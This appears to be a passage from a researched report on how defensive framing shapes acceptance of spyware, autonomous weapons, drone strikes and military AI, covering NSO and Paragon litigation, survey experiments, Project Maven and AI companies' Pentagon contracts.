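In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages against NSO. That October, Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages from about 376 times the compensation to nine times, or about $4 million, as reported in CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. She also permanently banned NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users. The ban may have been the more serious penalty, since NSO had told her that it could "force NSO out of business", as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre also reports.

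The ban took effect in January 2026. In June WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, alleging that the company had created test accounts and that somebody had used its spyware links against WhatsApp users. The alleged attacks involved fewer than ten people, mainly in Jordan and Lebanon, according to Jungco (2026), in *Meta*. NSO responded that WhatsApp had not adequately connected it to the activity. Hamilton refused the request on 16 October. WhatsApp had chosen to limit the detail in its evidence, and the evidence it did give was not "clear and convincing", according to Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*. NSO's appeal covers liability, the damages and the ban, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

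### Paragon and the immigration agency

Paragon Solutions, founded in Israel in 2019, presented itself as a more careful company that sold only to the United States and other democracies. In January 2025 WhatsApp said somebody had used Paragon's spyware, Graphite, to target about 90 WhatsApp users. Citizen Lab later confirmed infections of journalists and activists in Europe. An Italian parliamentary committee found that the country's intelligence services had lawfully watched some of the activists, but it found no evidence that they had hacked the best-known journalist.

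According to *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London* (Sandvik, 2026), Paragon cancelled its contracts with Italy's intelligence services without investigating the allegations of misuse, and it has no technical way to know whether customers misuse its spyware, Graphite. Paragon says Graphite stops working within about 12 hours if the company withholds updates, but this helps only after someone else discovers the abuse. The main safeguard is therefore Paragon's choice of customers, and an EU member state would pass almost any vetting.

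US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in September 2024. The Biden administration paused it within weeks to check it against the 2023 order, and the Trump administration revived it in August 2025. That October, Democratic members of Congress warned in a letter that ICE's use of spyware "threatens Americans’ freedom of movement and freedom of speech", as quoted in Truthout's *Lawmakers Demand Information About Potential Use of Paragon Spyware by ICE*.

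ICE (2026) replied on 1 April that it would use the technology against foreign terrorist organisations and the fentanyl trade, with the aim of "safeguarding national security". It promised to obey the Constitution and said the tool complied with Biden's order. But the Paragon contract had already ended. The Department of Homeland Security said in May that ICE no longer had a relationship with the company, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE to gain access to sophisticated foreign-made spyware*. It is unclear which tool, if any, ICE now uses.

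404 Media's *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract* describes how ICE blacked out almost all of the contract, including the objectives, when journalists sued for it. In a July letter from the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2026), Senator Gary Peters complained that his staff had first requested a briefing on the purchase in December and still had no substantive response. He gave ICE until 7 August to say whom, if anyone, it had targeted with Graphite and under what legal authority. The lawmakers' warning is untested, since no one has shown that ICE used Graphite on anybody. Officials have weakened the warning by naming enemies in their answers and withholding the records.

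### New owners

In October 2025 NSO confirmed that American investors had bought a controlling stake in it. Its new chairman was David Friedman, President Trump's former ambassador to Israel. NSO has spent nearly $8 million on lobbying in the United States since 2020, and its main aim is thought to be getting off the trade blacklist. It was still on the list in June 2026, when Meta's *Fighting Spyware* (2026) urged the government to keep it there. Meta has an obvious interest because it owns WhatsApp, but the original reasons for the listing still apply.

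Other restrictions have weakened. In December 2025 the US Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, which makes the spyware Predator. Two months later a Greek court convicted one of them over abuses of Predator in Greece. Paragon, now American-owned, was due to list on Nasdaq around the end of 2026 as part of a company called REDLattice. A specialist quoted in *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year* (Smalley, 2026) expected the listing to force more disclosure but thought it a bad sign for efforts to limit the spread of spyware.

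In 2026 researchers were still finding spyware used against the same kinds of target. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) identified a Pegasus attack on Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protests. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reports that it was the first Pegasus infection of 2026 that the group had confirmed by examining a phone. eSecurity Planet's *AdFection Zero-Click Spyware Attack Hits Al Jazeera* (2026) reports that in October Citizen Lab traced infections at the broadcaster to Candiru, almost five years after the company joined NSO on the blacklist. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in April 2026 that about 100 countries had access to spyware or similar tools.

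## 2013 to 2026: experiments on whether defensive framing changes opinion

A survey experiment can test whether calling a technology defensive makes people more willing to accept it. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, ask each group the same question with a few words changed, and compare the answers. Random assignment should make the groups similar in age, politics and everything else, so a large difference in their answers can be attributed to the wording.

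Suppose 1,000 people are split at random into two equal groups. One group reads that a new weapon would protect their country's troops, and the other reads about the same weapon without that claim. If 55% of the first group and 45% of the second approve, the claim probably made a difference. If it had no effect, a gap of more than about six points would occur only one time in 20. An ordinary opinion poll asks everybody the same question, so it can measure support but not show what caused it.

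### Carpenter, Horowitz and autonomous weapons

Many of these experiments concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans about them and published the results in Duck of Minerva's *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). She found 55% opposed, 26% in favour and 18% unsure. Asked to explain their answers, supporters most often said that the weapons would protect American troops, but opposition was highest among people on active duty. In Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 52% of Americans were opposed and 24% in favour.

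Campaigners for a ban used such figures in a legal argument based on the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war that appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, doubted that public opposition was firm enough to support this argument. He presented his research to a UN meeting on the weapons in April 2015 (CNAS, *Presentation on Public Opinion and Security Issues of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2015). Peter Asaro, who spoke there for a group of scientists and other experts critical of the weapons, agreed with him that public opinion and public conscience are different (Asaro (2015), in *ICRAC second statement on Overarching Issues, 2015 CCW Expert Meeting*).

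Horowitz published his experiment the following year. Among people who received no extra information, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure, which was close to Carpenter's result. Other groups read a reason to want the weapons. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reports that support was 61% when the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better than the alternatives, and 41% when they were offensive and worked no better. Support also rose when people read that other countries or violent groups were developing such weapons.

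The two descriptions differ in effectiveness as well as purpose, so the 20-point gap is weaker evidence for the effect of defensive framing than it seems. Some people may have approved of the protective weapon only because it worked. Measuring the effect of the defensive purpose alone would require comparing a protective weapon with an offensive one that works equally well.

Effectiveness probably explains a good part of the gap. In a later experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 999 Americans read about a commander who could send either a remote-controlled or an autonomous drone against insurgents. The mission was the same in all five versions, but the risk of hitting the wrong target varied. When the autonomous drone was even slightly less likely to make that mistake, opinion shifted sharply towards using it. Telling people that military officers would take responsibility for any civilian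 deaths had no clear effect.

Biały and colleagues describe a 2015 international online survey in which 56% of respondents said that autonomous weapons should not be developed or used, while 85% said that they should not be used for attack. At least 29% objected to offensive use without rejecting the weapons altogether. The survey did not randomly vary its wording, so it cannot show how many people a defensive description would win over, but it suggests that many distinguish attack from other uses.

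Carpenter objected to Horowitz's experiment in another Duck of Minerva article. She argued that people usually give the answer a leading question invites, and that all his scenarios favoured the weapons. He had asked people to assume that the weapons saved soldiers or worked well, but never that they malfunctioned, killed civilians or made wars more likely. In her view, he had measured how far people would set aside their moral concerns for practical reasons, which reveals little about their conscience. She compared this to asking about torture after telling people that a bomb is about to explode and that torture works.

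Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he had never claimed to measure conscience. He wanted to know whether opinion depended on context, and concluded that it did. He argued that most people know little about these weapons, so a question without context records a first reaction that may not last. Politicians and campaigners will supply a context as soon as the subject becomes important. He admitted that he had not tested a scenario in which the weapons performed worse, which he strongly suspected would increase opposition. Carpenter answered in the comments that she objected only to his using a survey experiment to cast doubt on the legal argument, not to survey experiments in general.

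Horowitz's method is more useful for studying the effect of defensive framing, because officials do give reasons when they ask the public to accept a weapon. But Carpenter's criticism means that Horowitz's results show how people respond when they hear only the case in favour, and in a public debate they would usually hear objections too. Opponents also use frames. The campaign against these weapons calls them "killer robots", and Carpenter has defended it against the charge that the phrase was a scare tactic.

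### Official claims and legal criticism

Experiments on drone strikes have tested whether hearing objections changes people's support. Between 2011 and 2014, most polls showed that Americans supported the strikes. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist then at Cornell University, noticed that the questions usually described the targets as terrorists or suspected terrorists, as the government did, and didn't mention that officials might have identified the wrong people. In an experiment she described in Good Authority, about 52% of people supported the strikes when the question raised no doubts. Support fell to between 27% and 29% when it mentioned uncertainty about who the targets were and the possible harm to civilians. Doubts about whether the strikes were legally authorised made no significant difference.

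A poll that uses the official description can therefore make support for a programme look firmer than it is. Politicians may then take the poll as a sign of the national mood, as Kreps pointed out, and feel less pressure to change the policy.

Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace next examined whether it matters who makes an argument. In September 2013 they gave a national sample of American adults different statements about drone strikes before asking for their opinion. In some, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, defended the strikes as effective and lawful. In others, the United Nations or Human Rights Watch said that the strikes did not work, violated other countries' sovereignty or did too little to protect civilians. A control group read no argument.

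The legal criticisms lowered approval by six to eight percentage points, the researchers report in *International law and US public support for drone strikes* (OpenGlobalRights). Criticism of the strikes' effectiveness had about half that effect, and the government's claims added little support. In *International law, military effectiveness, and public support for drone strikes*, Kreps and Wallace (2016) conclude that outside critics can influence opinion even on an important national security question, especially when they argue from law.

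This result is encouraging for people who give warnings, but it does not show that the official case was weak. By 2013 Americans had heard for years that drones killed terrorists and kept the country safe, and most already approved of the strikes. Repeating the argument may have had little effect because it had already persuaded everyone it could. The experiment also guaranteed the critics an audience. In ordinary politics, many people never read a statement from Human Rights Watch, and officials control most of the information about secret strikes.

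An article in openDemocracy raised a different objection, that Kreps and Wallace had not asked people to compare drones with other options. Somebody who dislikes drone strikes might still prefer them to an invasion. The article also noted that the experiment does not explain why Americans care about international law. One possibility is that they want someone other than their own government to vouch for the use of force. A later Cornell survey is consistent with this. *International approval shapes public perceptions of drone warfare* (Hanchett 2022) reports that people were more likely to support strikes, and to consider them legitimate, when an organisation such as the United Nations had approved them.

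### Homeland defence in Japan

None of these experiments compared defending one's own country with another kind of war. Arai and Matsumoto (2023), in *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, came closer. In June 2022 they asked people in Japan to imagine making decisions for a country at war. If the country sent soldiers into an urban battle, it would suffer 10 casualties and the enemy 200, half of them civilians. If it sent autonomous weapons instead, it would suffer none and the enemy 100.

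When the country was unnamed, 48.8% of people chose the autonomous weapons and 24% refused to use them. When the country was Japan and it was defending itself, 58.4% chose them and 19.8% refused. The rest found it hard to decide.

Arai and Matsumoto say this gives some support to the idea that people accept such weapons more readily in homeland defence, but that the difference is not significant. That seems too cautious. Of the 445 people, 260 chose the weapons for Japan's defence and 217 for the other war, and even two separate random groups of that size would rarely differ so much by chance.

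The study's design is a better reason for caution. The same people answered every scenario and only the order was random, so they could see what had changed and may have thought they ought to respond to it. The homeland version also changed whose soldiers were in danger, and people might have wanted to protect Japanese troops just as much in a war that Japan had started. The researchers discarded almost two-thirds of the 1,200 responses after quality checks, so the remaining respondents may not represent the Japanese public.

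### Rivals, enemies and fear of AI

Defence officials often argue that a country must develop AI weapons because its rivals will. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports on a Gallup poll, conducted with the American nonprofit Special Competitive Studies Project, in which 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. If other countries developed them first, 53% would support it and 32% would oppose it. The poll also found that 87% thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) notes that the answers echo how American defence officials describe the AI race with China.

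Gallup did not report assigning the two questions to separate random groups, so the poll is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment. A person who has just opposed the weapons may take the follow-up question as an invitation to reconsider. Still, the 14-point rise in support is in the same direction as Horowitz's result.

*AI on the Battlefield?*, a more recent experiment with 2,500 people in the United States, confirms the effect but makes it harder to explain. Support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when people learned that rivals were already developing them, and also when they learned that allies were. The study concludes that security concerns can override opposition to such weapons. Fear of a rival fits that explanation well, but an ally's weapons pose little threat. People may also have wanted their country to keep up, or have taken the news as a sign that such weapons were becoming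 normal.

In the same experiment, competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. Officials often treat a race as a reason to avoid restrictions, but the respondents seem to have seen no contradiction between building the same weapons as other countries and wanting an agreement to limit them all. The question concerned international limits, however, and people might respond differently to a domestic law that restricted American companies but not Chinese ones.

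Rocco, in *New Poll*, reports on a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. In it, 75% of Americans agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement. The question contrasted this with leaving such decisions "entirely to AI systems", which few people would probably choose.

*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, tested whether support for autonomous weapons in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China depended on whether the enemy was described as a terrorist group or an aggressive state. A difference might be expected if people accept these weapons because they feel threatened. Many earlier experiments had used terrorist targets, which might have inflated support. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the enemy's identity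 had no significant effect. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target did affect support, similarly in all four countries.

Both versions gave people an enemy to defend against, so this result does not mean that defensive framing fails. It suggests that the word "terrorist" adds little once a threat is present. Together with *Algorithmic Aversion?*, it also suggests that claims about accuracy may persuade people more than claims about the enemy. American officials made both kinds of claims when they defended drone strikes.

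The largest recent survey, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to killing without human intervention. People who worried more about the risks of AI were more supportive of its military use, although the researchers had expected the opposite. After allowing for other attitudes, each extra point of concern on a seven-point scale was associated with about 0.1 of a point more support, compared with 0.45 of a point for belief in AI's benefits.

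Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may be reasoning as states do in a security dilemma. If AI is dangerous and other countries are developing it, an army without it could look vulnerable. They add that worried people may instead see AI as powerful, for good and ill. They cannot tell from their survey which explanation is right. The survey did not vary respondents' fears at random, so the result does not show that frightening people about AI would make them support its military use.

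One question in the survey is a modest test of defensive language. It called the fully autonomous weapon a "defense system", but the weapon was still the least popular of the six uses in every country. Even so, its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, and only slightly. No comparison group read about the same weapon under another name, so the survey can't show how much the word "defense" helped.

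### Surveillance

In July 2013, a few weeks after Edward Snowden's first disclosures, the Pew Research Center gave Americans randomly varied descriptions of the government's collection of phone and internet data. Support was higher when the description mentioned fighting terrorism. It was also higher when the description mentioned court approval, although respondents could not judge how strict the court had been.

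Other evidence comes mainly from surveys. In a 2019 four-country study reviewed by Biały and colleagues, 67% of people in China accepted facial recognition, compared with 50% in the United States, 48% in Britain and 38% in Germany. In all four countries, people who believed it improved security were considerably more likely to accept it. That belief may lead to acceptance, but people who already like the technology may also be more inclined to believe it keeps them safe.

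A 2024 American survey in the same review asked about several uses of each tool. The answers show how much the stated purpose matters.

| Tool | A more accepted use | Less accepted uses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-assessment software | Emergencies such as hurricanes: over 80% | Predicting violent crime: under 45%; predicting immigration violations: 36% |
| Licence plate readers | Following a car linked to a crime: almost 80% | Identifying the owners of cars at polling places: under 30% |
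| Phone location tracking | Following someone who seems likely to commit a crime: almost 70% | Following people at protests: more opposed than in favour |

These figures help explain why function creep is politically useful. An agency that asked to track protesters' phones would face more opposition than support. If it asks to track likely criminals, it can win a large majority, and the equipment it buys will work just as well at a protest. The survey had no question on whether people would still support tracking likely criminals if they expected the agency to track protesters later. Fewer than a quarter trusted the government's use of facial recognition, so many may already suspect that such tracking would spread to protesters.

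### From questionnaires to decisions

Survey experiments make defensive claims look more certain than they are in practice. A researcher can tell participants that a weapon protects troops or rarely hits the wrong target, and the participants have to take this as true. Officials make the same claims about real weapons without being sure of them, as the American military did after its drone strike in Kabul in 2021. People who have seen such claims turn out to be false may be harder to persuade.

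Researchers also usually ask for opinions immediately after people read the message, and the effect of a single message often fades within days, so the experiments could overstate the effect of a defensive frame. They could also understate it, because governments may repeat a frame for years, which no experiment reproduces. Most of the evidence is American, so *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein, 2025) extended the research to Italy, Poland and Germany.

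A larger difficulty is that the public seldom decides whether a programme goes ahead. Kreps and Wallace argue that opinion still affects how long one can last, citing former CIA director Michael Hayden, who said that no president could keep doing something for long without "broad popular support". That is plausible for drone strikes, which were widely reported, but the public could not object to the NSA's bulk collection of phone records while it was secret. The people who accepted the defensive case for that programme were presidents, government lawyers, judges and a few members of Congress. Experiments on the general public reveal little about how such officials respond, since officials hear the argument in private, often with classified evidence, and may be blamed if they refuse and an attack follows.

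## 2017 to 2025: AI companies accept military work

The American military buys its most advanced AI from private companies, so their engineers and managers also have to accept the case for military work. Thousands of Google employees rejected it in 2018, but by July 2025 Google and three other leading AI companies had contracts with the Pentagon.

### What Project Maven did

Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, set up Project Maven in April 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. His memorandum, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017), ordered a team to develop software that would find objects in the video, first for the campaign against Islamic State and then for other intelligence work. The word "warfare" in the team's name made its military purpose plain, and Work's stated aim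 was to keep an advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors".

People labelled objects in old footage, and Project Maven's software learned from these examples to recognise 38 classes of object. It then checked new video frame by frame and drew a box around anything it recognised. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon", according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*.

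Maven's early software was poor. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, describes the software's first use in Somalia in late 2017. Special forces found it useless and disconnected it. They later tried it again, and during a live raid it detected someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen, though more than half of its detections were still wrong.

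### Google's assurance and the letter

In March 2018, Google said its work on AI for Pentagon drones was "for non-offensive uses only" and that it was supplying open-source tools for unclassified data, Conger and Cameron reported in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. The "non-offensive" description was narrowly accurate, because the software labelled images and people decided what to do about them. But the military watches drone video partly to decide whom to attack.

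Google's managers also expected the work to grow. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes a sales executive who expected $15 million over 18 months at first, and a programme budget that would rise to $250 million a year. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud division, reportedly told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. Google had signed it through another company, with terms that prevented either side from announcing it alone. Fei-Fei Li, the cloud division's chief scientist, worried in one email about reports that Google was "secretly building AI weapons".

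Greene had assured employees that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or launch weapons. In a letter printed by IT-Online (2018), employees replied that this ruled out only a few direct uses and that "once it's delivered it could easily be used to assist in these tasks." They also predicted that Maven would irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to recruit. EFF, a digital rights group, separately warned that some people or objects flagged by such software would become missile targets.

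More than 4,000 employees eventually signed, and at least a dozen resigned. On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). A week later the company published its *AI Principles*, which ruled out weapons and anything else whose principal purpose or use was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". They also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms".

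Google's new rule was weaker than the promise its employees had asked for, which was never to build "warfare technology". The rule might not have prohibited Maven, because Google could have argued that the principal purpose of labelling drone video was intelligence. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that he did not explain how anyone could hold the company to its principles.

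### From labelling video to proposing strikes

Kraus reports that Google's algorithms supported Maven in Afghanistan until Google's contract ended. Another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Microsoft and Amazon also worked on Maven, but the data company Palantir became the main contractor and built the Maven Smart System, which combines video, satellite images and other intelligence on one map.

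*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains how an officer can use Maven to attack a target. AI models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. The officer selects one, and the system ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer chooses a weapon, orders the attack and watches the result, all on the same system. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting unit that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

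Defense officials have confirmed the change in purpose and demonstrated these functions publicly. In March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said one system now took users from identifying a target to "actioning that target". War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, likewise describes Maven as an intelligence analysis tool that the military has since applied to targeting.

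Most details of Maven's use in particular wars come from journalists and their sources. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, an American army unit used Maven to find Russian targets and passed their locations to Ukrainian forces. The unit called the targets "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia. Kraus, drawing on Manson's interviews, reports that it sent 267 on its busiest day. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, Manson reports an intelligence official's claim that image-recognition software had raised the number of targets American forces could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. These figures describe capacity rather than actual strikes, and the official worked for an agency that helped to run Maven.

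The evidence on Iran is also mixed. US Central Command has said that it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war, and that AI tools cut some work from days or hours to seconds. But it has not named the tools. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that her own reporting had established that the tools included Maven and Claude, Anthropic's language model. CSIS also states that Maven helped strike those targets. Nobody has published how many of the targets the software proposed, how long officers spent checking each one, or how many were mistakes. Manson also said that the pace of the attacks was not necessarily due to AI.

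People still make the final decision to attack, although they do less of the work leading up to it. One officer told Manson that he approved the software's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that by September 2026 every American combatant command was using Maven, and officials were extending it to supplies and budgets.

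### Were the employees right?

The employees' main warning, that the military could easily use Maven's technology to help launch weapons, proved correct. Officials have shown the system doing this, and General Chris Donahue, who expanded its use in support of Ukraine, agreed with Manson that it was a weapons system. EFF's warning about missile strikes proved correct for the same reason. The narrower claim that Google's own code helped to kill someone is untested. The Intercept (2019) reported that the Pentagon refused to release any of about 5,000 pages of records on Maven.

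The prediction came true, but this does not show that the use was wrong. Many people would consider helping Ukraine hit an invading army a good use of the software. The employees objected to any part in "the business of war", so for them it was harmful whoever the target was.

Their prediction about Google's brand is also untested, because the company withdrew before it could suffer lasting damage from Maven.

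Google described its work on Maven as defensive, but its managers still gave way to the employees' warning within three months. The Pentagon was harder to persuade. Manson found that Cukor and his supporters had intended from the outset to use AI for targeting, while people publicly said that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. If she is right, the employees understood the project better than the public assurances suggested. The denials and withheld records weakened their warning outside Google, though Work had justified Maven more by military advantage than by defence.

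### New rules and the reasons for them

On 10 January 2024, OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" applications from its usage policy, but still told customers not to harm people or develop weapons. A spokesman said there were "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as helping the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to secure open-source software. This reason was defensive, but OpenAI could have allowed such work with a much narrower exception.

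That December OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, to improve systems that detect and respond to hostile drones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the technology would protect American military personnel. His reason was defensive, and the threat was real, since a drone had killed three American soldiers in Jordan that January. But weapons that shoot down drones can also protect an advancing army. The Washington Post reported that some OpenAI employees asked how the company would stop the military from using its technology against crewed aircraft. Managers replied that the partnership covered only defensive systems.

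Anthropic changed its rules in June 2024 so that selected government agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but it kept its ban on designing or using weapons. Its examples included a defensive use, warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. When it agreed in November to supply Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir, it emphasised better analysis and efficiency instead. CSIS reports that Claude later powered the language functions of the Maven Smart System. Manson also reports that Anthropic applied unsuccessfully in 2026 to join a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms.

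Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that companies and governments with democratic values should create AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security", as quoted by Fortune (2025). Protecting people and supporting national security are at least partly defensive aims. According to Computer Weekly, the executives also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Such competition is a reason to build AI quickly and could justify almost any military use. They did not mention the deleted pledges. Senator Markey's office published a letter to Google that criticised the pledges' replacement as vague.

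In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI agents, which carry out tasks with several steps. The Pentagon did not specify the missions, but its AI chief at the time, Doug Matty, said the technology would support its "warfighting domain" as well as intelligence and business systems (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). OpenAI, which had announced its contract in June, gave gentler examples, such as health care for service members and "proactive cyber defense". Anthropic said it would help to anticipate hostile uses of AI. xAI advertised a product line called Grok for Government.

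### The case for the change

Supporters of military AI told Manson that it could deter a war with China, or help to win one. The deterrence claim is hard to test, because when deterrence succeeds, no attack happens. Ukraine's use of such tools is better evidence that they can serve defence.

Some supporters also argue that AI would save civilians. One member of the Maven team claimed that the ten Afghans killed by the American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the technology. That is speculation, because the crew had misunderstood what they saw, and software that correctly labelled a car and some containers might not have corrected them. Faster targeting could also encourage commanders to order more strikes.

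A different argument appeals to democracy, since voters choose the government that commands the army but not Google's managers or the people who signed its letter. After the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said the department could not leave military rules "in the hands of one private company" (quoted in Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). He has a point, although Google's employees had only refused to do the work themselves, and the Pentagon was free to hire Palantir. Toh and Mullins add that buying from companies can itself weaken public control. The military rents the Maven Smart System from Palantir and has limited ability to inspect the software that guides its decisions. Maven's budget is also classified, so voters know little about the programme.

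The 4,000 people who signed the 2018 letter were also a minority, about one in twenty employees of Google's parent company. Not signing doesn't prove support, but other evidence suggests that many specialists did not object to such work. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 American AI professionals and reported in 2020 that about three-quarters felt positive or neutral about Pentagon-funded projects. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) found that business leaders at AI companies saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer and were put off mainly by its contracting rules.

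Employees who object now have less influence. In spring 2026 about 1,000 people signed a letter against Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks, and the company told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. An engineer who had resigned over Maven said that layoffs had weakened employees' position and that after 2018 Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists staff could use to organise (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

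## 2025 and 2026: frontier AI presented as national defence

When the Pentagon signed contracts with four leading AI companies in July 2025, the companies' leaders were already arguing that democracies needed frontier AI for protection. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expected AI to become powerful enough to decide wars and saw no reason to assume it would favour democracy. He therefore wanted a coalition of democracies to build AI quickly, protect its supply of advanced chips and keep such chips from rivals. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to countries that supported it. In January 2026 he added that democracies should not use AI in ways that would make them more like their autocratic enemies.

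Amodei's argument assumes that democracies, even if they don't always behave well, would be less dangerous than a dictatorship that could use AI to watch every citizen. It also assumes that their lead will last, that their rivals will tolerate it, and that the leading country will remain a democracy. Amodei runs a company that sells the technology he wants democracies to build.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that any country could safely take such a lead. They define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". If one state came close to building it, its rivals would fear an AI that nobody controlled or an opponent they could not resist. They would therefore have reason to sabotage the project by hacking it or bombing its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the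 nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also want governments to keep advanced chips from terrorists and to adopt AI-enabled weapons.

The paper takes the security dilemma seriously, unlike much talk of winning a race. Its comparison with nuclear weapons is less convincing. A government can detect a missile launch, but it would have to guess how close a rival was to superintelligence, and a wrong guess could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear warnings before any escalation and more openness about data centres. Rivals would have to agree to much of this before the threat of sabotage could keep the peace.

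When the Trump administration sought advice on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, companies cited the same rivalry with China to support different requests. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The company asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted work, and Google made similar requests. Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports and for government tests of dangerous capabilities. The copyright request has the weakest connection to defence, since AI companies would want free training material even if China had no AI industry.

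Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the bluntest case for speed in a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Defense Department. He wanted the newest models in military hands within 30 days of their public release, and listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers". He wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do what people intend. Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk, though an army with obsolete software may lose. He made little effort to sound defensive, promising to make American forces "more lethal" and to secure "Military AI Dominance". By Hendrycks and colleagues' reasoning, a bid for dominance alarms rivals, although adopting existing models is less provocative than trying to build superintelligence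 first.

### Two objections to the race

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that removing AI rules makes a country safer. He argues that this belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that rules slow companies down, and that the extra speed brings more security than the lost rules provided. He challenges the first by reporting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and the second by pointing to environmental rules that he says helped to create electric-car makers such as Tesla.

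Abiri's point about the lead is the stronger one, because a few months' advantage does not justify a lasting loss of safeguards. But test scores do not measure how many chips an army has or how well it uses them. Rapid copying is also a problem for his own remedy, since American rules cannot stop a terrorist from downloading a foreign model. The appeal to competition has not always succeeded either. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The House passed the ban, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

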